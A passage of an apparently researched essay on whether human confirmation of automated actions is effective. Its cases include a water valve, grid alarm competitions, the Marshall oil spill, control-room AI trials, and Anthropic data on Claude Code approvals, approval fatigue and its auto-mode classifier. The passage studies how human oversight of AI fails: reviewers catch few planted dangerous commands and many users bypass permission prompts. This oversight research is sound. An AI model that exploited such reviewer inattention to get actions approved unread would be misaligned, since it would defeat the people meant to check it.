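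The water utility could do the same on a night when a hard frost makes bursts likely. After calling the hospital, the operator could authorise the controller to close valve 17 if two independent instruments showed a very large loss of water. The authorisation would expire at six in the morning, or earlier if the hospital's tank fell below a set level.

An armed closure needs only 60 seconds for detection and 120 for valve travel, which leaves 420 of the 600 seconds. The controller could spend two more minutes monitoring the flow to improve the evidence before acting, and the closure would still finish in 300 seconds.

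The weakness of arming a scheme in advance is that the operator approves a response to an event that has not happened yet. A fire crew opening hydrants might create the same conditions as a burst, and the scheme would act before anyone could notice the difference. Arming therefore suits faults that are easy to distinguish from other events. An operator may also forget that a scheme is armed, so the control-room screen should show every armed scheme and when it expires.

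### Warnings ahead of time

A system can also gain time by predicting that it will need help. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that rewarded software for doing this on a simulated power grid. The French grid company RTE ran the competition with research partners, and 100 participants entered.

Each agent had to keep the grid running through 24 simulated weeks, in steps of five minutes, while another program disconnected power lines about once a day. When an agent had little confidence in its own actions, it could send an alarm about one of three regions. Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which represented how much attention the operator could spare. The budget held at most three units and recovered at 1.5 units a day, so an agent that had used all its units had to wait 16 hours before it could send another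 alarm.

If the grid then failed, an alarm counted only if the agent had sent it between 10 and 60 minutes beforehand. The ideal was 35 minutes, which the organisers considered long enough for an operator to study the problem. With *L* as the warning time in minutes, the published scores fit the formula

100 × [1 − ((*L* − 35) / 25)²] × *F*,

where *F* is 1 if the agent named the right region and 0.67 if it did not. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but its results match the squared version.) An agent scored 100 if the grid survived the week and lost 200 if the grid failed without a valid alarm. These scores made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid determined the rest.

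The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. Judging by the scores, only one of those nine warnings named the right region. The winner used its budget more carefully. It looked four steps ahead and sent an alarm only when it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. The runner-up tended to react to each overload as it appeared. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

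A further experiment showed that valid warnings are harder to give when an agent is also good at solving problems. With simple alarm rules, an agent that took no action gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios. An agent that tried to fix overloads did so in only 10, because it wasted alarms on problems it then solved. Adding a simulation of possible line failures raised these counts to 21 and 13, respectively.

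The attention budget was the organisers' assumption, and no human operator received the alarms. The budget is useful because it makes an agent choose which problems deserve a person's time. For a later competition in 2023, the organisers replaced the regional alarms with alerts in which an agent warns that it could not cope with losing a particular line.

Early warning would greatly help a busy operator. With two requests every five minutes, 51% of answers miss a limit of 410 seconds, but only about 3% would miss a limit of 35 minutes. Gradual overloads can give that much notice, though a pipe that splits suddenly usually gives none.

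### Using the wait

While the operator decides, the controller can test the valve's power supply, calculate how fast the valve can close without a damaging surge, and alert the hospital and the repair crew. None of these steps commits the utility to closing the valve or requires the controller to reserve it.

The controller can also begin with a small step that is easy to undo. It could close valve 17 halfway as soon as it sends the request, which would barely affect the hospital's supply. If the operator refused, the controller would reopen the valve. Because the valve would already be half closed, the operator would have another 60 seconds to answer. With one request every five minutes, the share of late answers would fall from 13% to about 10%.

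Closing the valve partway brings a modest gain and adds risks. A valve that has not moved for years may stick halfway. The operator may also feel committed to a closure that has already begun. Closing valve 17 normally requires confirmation, so the utility would have to approve the partial closure in advance and test how far the valve can close without changing the hospital's pressure.

### Fault isolation with and without an operator

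When a tree falls on a local power line, automatic protection cuts the current within a fraction of a second, often for everyone on the line. Software can then locate the damaged section, open the switches on either side of it and reconnect the other customers through a neighbouring line. Some utilities let the software do this automatically, while others have an operator check the switching first.

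In 2014 the US Department of Energy published field results from five utilities that had installed such systems. Automatic switching typically took less than a minute, but switching could take five minutes or more when an operator had to validate it. The systems cut the number of customers affected by an outage by up to 45% and the total time customers spent without power by up to 51%.

To see how much the operator's check can lengthen an outage, suppose a fault cuts off 2,000 customers, switching can reconnect 1,500 of them, and the repair takes 90 minutes.

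| Method | Reconnection of 1,500 customers | Customer-minutes without power | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the repair | 90 minutes | 180,000 | None |
| Operator validates the switching | 5 minutes | 52,500 | 71% |
| Automatic switching | 1 minute | 46,500 | 74% |

On this measure, the operator's check does little harm. It makes the official reliability statistics look far worse, because US utilities generally count only interruptions of more than five minutes. If validation took six minutes, all 2,000 customers would be counted, compared with 500 under automatic switching. A utility judged by the number of interruptions therefore has a strong incentive to remove the check, even if customers gain only a few minutes.

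Waiting minutes for an operator's confirmation may be worthwhile when it protects repair crews. The utility could switch automatically by default and require confirmation whenever a crew has reported that it is on the line.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power because of a rapid rise in voltage. The official reports describe manual measures that were far too slow for the final collapse. According to a timeline published in October 2025 by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, the first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57 and the collapse was complete by 12:33:24. An operator would need much longer than those 27 seconds to read and answer a request.

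In the half hour before that, power had begun to swing back and forth across the European grid, and operators had responded by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. These measures calmed the swings but also helped raise the voltage in Spain. At about 12:26 the Spanish grid company, Red Eléctrica, arranged for another power plant to start up and help control the voltage, but the plant needed roughly an hour and a half to start. Operators could also connect shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, but only manually. An automatic scheme could have connected the available reactors as soon as the voltage passed a limit.

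Faster automation might not have been enough. Many generators disconnected automatically to protect themselves from the high voltage, and their loss pushed the voltage higher still. Automatic schemes then cut off customers to balance supply and demand, but could not stop the collapse. Each device may have protected its own equipment while the grid as a whole got worse, so engineers have to test how these devices act together.

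People had enough time to decide carefully only much earlier. According to the Spanish government's report of June 2025, one of the ten power plants scheduled to help control the voltage became unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it.

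## Whether operators check what they confirm

The request to close valve 17 reached the operator at 2:09. Suppose the operator confirms it eight seconds later, too soon to have read it, and nobody has asked the fire service about the hydrants. The gateway still receives a valid signature for the right valve, well before the 2:25 deadline, and the audit record shows nothing wrong.

If the operator's catch rate, the share of bad proposals refused, is *c*, a confirmation divides the risk from bad proposals by

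1 / (1 − *c*).

An operator who catches half of the errors halves the risk. Engineers usually allow for a tenfold reduction from an operator's response, which would require catching nine in ten.

### How a check turns into a reflex

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. ISA-18.2, the alarm standard, gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example. Fewer than ten in the ten minutes after a major upset is manageable, according to EEMUA 191, a widely used guide. Before the Milford Haven explosion, alarms arrived at 25 a minute, about 25 times both figures. At that rate, operators can do little except silence them, and a confirmation request among them looks like one more thing to clear from the screen.

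Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The controller's proposal comes with an explanation, and the operator may then interpret everything else to fit that explanation. In the water-main case, an operator who has already accepted that the main has burst may treat the call to the fire service as a formality. The habit is hard to break because it usually leads to the right decision. If four in five proposals are right, an operator who agrees with every one will be wrong only a fifth of the time.

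Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at the requests. A water operator who has confirmed two hundred harmless actions in a month may likewise learn to press the button without reading, much as train drivers learn to silence a warning horn.

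### Seventeen hours at Marshall

The control room in the 2010 Marshall pipeline accident had no AI, but its staff had to make the same kind of judgement as the water operator when they decided whether a fall in pressure meant a broken pipe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed their decisions from recorded calls, system data and interviews.

Enbridge operated Line 6B, a crude-oil pipeline across Michigan, from a control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The pipe split near Marshall at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Three alarms appeared on the operator's screen almost at once. By 6:03 the leak-detection software, which compares the oil entering a section of pipe with the oil leaving it, had also raised the alarm for its largest category of leak.

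The shift lead called the analyst who interpreted that software. The analyst blamed column separation, a pocket of vapour that forms where the pressure is too low to keep the pipe full of liquid. Such a pocket can cause a false leak alarm by making the software unreliable. But a rupture also empties part of the pipe and produces the same signs. The alarm soon cleared, as these alarms do whenever the oil stops flowing, and the operators stopped worrying about it, although the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero for ten hours.

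A new crew took over at about eight. Enbridge required the crews to exchange certain information but did not require them to write it down. The incoming operator and one of the shift leads later said nobody had told them about the leak alarm.

The new operator restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. The leak alarm returned within eight minutes, and a second analyst again blamed column separation. Enbridge's procedures required a shutdown if ten minutes of pumping did not clear the problem. The company had adopted this limit after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when its staff had also blamed column separation and pumped oil into a broken pipe for more than an hour. This time, a shift lead and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping. Another shift lead, working from a draft procedure, estimated that the pipe would take about 20 minutes to fill.

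The operator told a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking. One of the two." He was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only about 71,000 gallons since the restart. He shut the line down at 5:03.

At 6:35 a shift lead consulted the on-call supervisor, who saw two possibilities, a leak or column separation. The analyst called the alarm false because the software was unreliable during column separation, but this assumed that the problem was column separation and not a leak. The supervisor approved another attempt, and the operator pumped from 7:20 to 7:52. The pressure downstream of Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch.

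On the third shift, an operator went back through the data and found the sharp fall in pressure from the previous evening. A shift lead then asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the pipe. The manager did not think it necessary, because nobody had telephoned about a spill, and he accepted a third start. Residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since the previous evening. At 11:17 a gas company worker telephoned Enbridge to report oil in a creek, and the control room closed the valves a minute later.

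| Time | Decision | Step of the loop that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 6:05 p.m. | Staff accept column separation as the cause | Verify: the alarm clears, but nobody explains the zero pressure |
| About 8 p.m. | The crews change without passing on the alarm | Propose: the new crew plans a restart without the evidence against it |
| 4:24 a.m. | Staff pump past the ten-minute limit | Pause: they override the rule that should have stopped them |
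| 6:35 a.m. | The supervisor approves a second start | Answer: he relies on the analyst, and nobody looks for another cause |
| 7:52 a.m. | The operator stops pumping, but nobody declares a leak | Verify: the result contradicts the explanation, and staff keep the explanation |
| 10:16 a.m. | The manager decides against an inspection | Sense: he turns down evidence from outside the control room |

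The pipe released about 843,000 gallons, and 81% of that came out during the two restarts. If the staff had missed the rupture but left the line shut, the spill would have been about a fifth as large. The cleanup cost more than $767 million, and about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil.

At Marshall, people dismissed the software, which was right, and deferred to a colleague, the analyst, who offered both an explanation and a course of action. This was therefore not a case of automation bias. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's leader in practice, although the operator had the authority to stop the flow and the supervisor had to approve the second start. The supervisor's approval added little protection because he depended on the analyst's judgement. An AI controller could easily acquire the same influence as the analyst, because its proposals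 also combine an explanation with an action.

Past false alarms made column separation a plausible explanation. One analyst said it accounted for three of the five calls he got in a typical shift. But Line 6B had produced only three such alarms since July 2009, none of them near Marshall. Column separation usually forms at high points, and the ground near Marshall is fairly flat. A confirmation request could help by showing how often the proposed explanation has been right at that location.

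The ten-minute limit failed even though Enbridge had written it to prevent this mistake. Canada's regulator, the National Energy Board, also found that the company had not followed approved procedures. A person could override the limit by finding a reason it did not apply. For a hazard this serious, the software should enforce the limit, and only someone with new evidence, such as a report from a crew at the site, should be able to extend it.

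### Experiments with AI advice in a control room

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested AI advice with chemical engineering students in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had written procedures on screen, and the other had the same procedures plus an AI suggestion box. The paper gives a total of 47 participants but group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.

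The AI identified the likely cause of a fault, sometimes before an alarm sounded, and recommended a procedure and a control setting. The participant had to acknowledge the suggestion and make the change by hand. Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. The researchers recorded participants' actions, eye movements and pulse, and used questionnaires to assess their workload and situational awareness, meaning how well they understood what was happening and what would happen next.

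The students with AI support reacted sooner, recovered from faults faster, chose more accurate settings and reported a lower workload, but the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. The AI group also scored lower on situational awareness, although the abstract reports an improvement. During critical alarms, these students looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the procedures they could have used to check them. In the scenario with the most alarms, their accuracy fell and their reported workload rose.

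This experiment can't measure automation bias, because the researchers designed the AI's advice to always be the best available. A student who trusted it without checking would have scored well. Students who trusted the AI more did react faster, but the same speed could be dangerous with a faulty controller.

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment on the same simulator, with 92 participants in four groups. Most were master's students, and many of them probably also appear in the other paper, so the two papers should not be counted as independent evidence.

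| Group | Alarms | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not ranked | Paper procedures |
| 2 | Ranked by importance | Paper procedures |
| 3 | Ranked by importance | Procedures on screen |
| 4 | Ranked by importance | Procedures on screen and AI suggestions |

Participants without ranked alarms took longer to react, acknowledged more alarms and opened more screens than they needed. Some followed the wrong procedure because they could not tell which alarm was critical.

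In the AI group, many participants preferred the on-screen procedures. Some used the AI only when they had too little time to follow a procedure in full, which is also when they had the least time to check its advice. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Participants often forgot to click the button that recorded their acceptance of a suggestion, so a log of those clicks would have been an unreliable record of which suggestions they used. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. A confirmation screen could cause the same mistake if "confirm" and "close" looked alike.

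Most of these findings come from watching the sessions, so they are better for identifying problems than for measuring how common they are. The participants were also not experienced operators. Among the six AI users whom Abbas and colleagues examined individually, the one with the least industry experience relied on the AI alone, while the one with the most used the procedures. Experience may therefore matter, but six people are too few to establish that.

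### What a 97% approval rate means

Coding agents provide far more data, because their users answer permission requests all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an article in a security newsletter, cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad, so a 97% approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness. The table compares three hypothetical reviewers who each answer 1,000 requests.

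| Reviewer | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks perfectly | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% | 29 |
| Catches only obvious errors | 100 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 70 |

To tell them apart, someone has to know which requests were bad.

Anthropic's users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as the choice of method, so the higher rejection rate does not reflect attention alone.

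Anthropic also ran a study in which it knew the correct response. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding task, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

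A catch rate of 13.6% reduces the risk by a factor of only about 1.16. In the earlier arithmetic for valve 17, waiting for a confirmation was worthwhile only if the operator caught more than one in five bad proposals. An operator no better than these testers would prevent an average of 2.7 units of harm per proposal, while the delay would cause 4.

Improving the controller makes confirmation harder to justify. If one proposal in twenty were wrong instead of one in five, operators would have to catch 95% of the wrong proposals, up from 20%, for confirmation to break even, because more of the waiting would delay correct actions. Operators would also see fewer mistakes and so have less reason to look for them.

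Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews each command instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, compared with about 16 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Adding human review after the classifier would therefore have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

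Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, so independent replication would be useful. The testers had no project of their own to protect and were not watching a physical process. A control-room operator who knows that a hospital depends on the valve may check more carefully. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked many safe commands too could still score well. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

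### Remedies and their evidence

**Fewer and better-grouped requests.** The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is the best available reason to ask less often, although long sessions may also have tired the testers in other ways. People who receive too many requests may turn off the check themselves. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A utility should not let operators turn off confirmation for the hospital's valve.

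Grouping actions into one request can help if it gives the operator a decision that needs thought. To isolate a burst, a controller might need to close four valves and slow two pumps. One request for the whole plan is easier to judge than six separate ones, because the operator can see who would lose water. The request should still list every movement, since an operator can miss one wrong valve in a long plan. Performance was better with ranked alarms in the Turin experiment, which also supports showing the most serious request first.

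Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators use their own judgement before the screen shows the AI's suggestion, though they didn't test this. For valve 17, the screen could show the pressures and flows, and the operator would record whether they point to a burst, heavy demand or a faulty sensor before seeing the controller's proposal. At Marshall, this would have put the operator's suspicion of a leak on record before the analyst explained it away.

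If the extra question took 45 seconds, it would use more than a tenth of the 410 seconds available for the larger break, so a utility should reserve it for rare, severe actions with minutes to spare. The answers would also show how often operators change their minds to agree with the controller, and how often the controller is wrong when they do.

A site can measure how often operators catch errors by occasionally sending a request with a deliberate mistake, such as a valve number that does not match the map. Airports test screeners the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. Anthropic's study shows that such a test can reveal a weakness that the approval rate hides, but it does not show whether repeated tests make people more careful.

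The gateway must be unable to execute a test request, whatever the operator answers, and it should withdraw the test if a real emergency begins. Operators should know that tests occur and learn the result of each one immediately. An operator may dismiss a real request as a test, so the rule should be to treat every request as real.

The decline in reviewers' attention over long sessions is a reason to give them breaks, though Anthropic did not test whether a break restores it. At Marshall, changing operators both helped and hurt. An operator on the third shift noticed the pressure drop that two earlier crews had missed or explained away, but information about the leak alarm was lost at the first shift change. A new reviewer therefore needs a written list of unexplained readings that doesn't begin with the previous crew's preferred explanation.

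Enbridge's operators practised responding to leaks and column separation on a simulator every year. But the simulator did not reproduce the leak-detection alarms, and the company did not train operators, shift leads and analysts together. The NTSB cites research that team training improves team performance. A useful drill for the water utility would test whether the operator still refuses when the controller proposes the wrong valve and a confident colleague supports it.

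### Measures a site can keep

A utility can collect four measures without much extra work:

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | Confirmations faster than anyone could read the request | A slow answer may only mean that the operator was busy elsewhere |
| Share modified | Operators never change a valve position or a time | Good proposals need few changes |
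| Share later reversed | Crews often undo confirmed actions | Some bad actions never come to light |
| Test requests caught | The share falls, or is low late in a shift | Operators may learn to recognise the tests |

The request for valve 17 takes about half a minute to read at an ordinary pace, so an answer after eight seconds is a clear warning that the operator may not have read it all. Disabling the button for a minimum time would hide this warning without ensuring that operators read the request. It is better to leave the button active and use the fast answers to find out which requests operators skip.

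Besides the share of confirmed actions that are later reversed, the utility should track how many refused proposals turn out to have been right. An operator who refuses everything would never confirm a bad action, but refusing a justified closure can let a road collapse, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that an operator is checking well either.

Test requests are the only one of the four measures for which the site knows the right answer beforehand, but the site needs many of them to estimate the catch rate precisely. If operators catch 14 of 20, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. One test a week produces 52 results a year, enough for a rough estimate for the whole control room but far too few to rank individual operators.

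Abbas and colleagues trained a model on plant readings, alarms and participants' actions to predict in real time who would fail to handle the scenario with the most alarms, and reported 95.8% accuracy. A control room could use a similar prediction to decide when to call in a colleague. But the participants were a small group of students, and the model predicted failure to control the plant, not careless approval of a bad proposal.

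### Whether a weak check is worse than none

Some critics argue that a weak check is worse than none, because it shifts blame to the operator without making anyone safer. If the hospital loses its water, the utility can produce a signed confirmation and call the accident human error. The objection is strong when the operator has no real chance to refuse, for example because the evidence is missing or requests arrive too fast.

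Writing about software, Jarmak notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) that reviewers can seem ineffective because the interface hid the evidence they needed. She also distinguishes an effective gate, where a refusal prevents the action, from an advisory review, where the system records the refusal but can still act. An operator who can only advise should not be held responsible for the result.

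Operators who have the power to refuse may still not use it. Enbridge's operators could stop the flow without fear of punishment, yet they followed the analyst. The NTSB looked beyond their mistakes and blamed organisational failures, including inadequate training of control-room staff. Investigators of a wrong closure at the water utility should likewise ask how many requests the operator had answered that night, what the screen showed, and how often other operators had missed similar test requests.

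A weak check also does harm when engineers overestimate it. If they assume in a safety analysis that operators catch 90% of bad proposals, but operators catch only 13.6%, more than eight times as many will get through as predicted. The utility may also have left out an automatic safeguard that it would otherwise have installed.

A weak check is still useful when delay does almost no harm. Catching even one bad proposal in ten is then a benefit, as long as the safety analysis doesn't assume a higher rate. For valve 17, however, delay is harmful. If operators caught fewer than one in five test requests of this kind, the utility should stop relying on their confirmation until it had improved the review. In the meantime, it could use its agreement with the hospital to let the controller close the valve after independent instruments had confirmed the loss of water. The utility would then be clearly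 responsible for that decision, because no operator would have signed for it.
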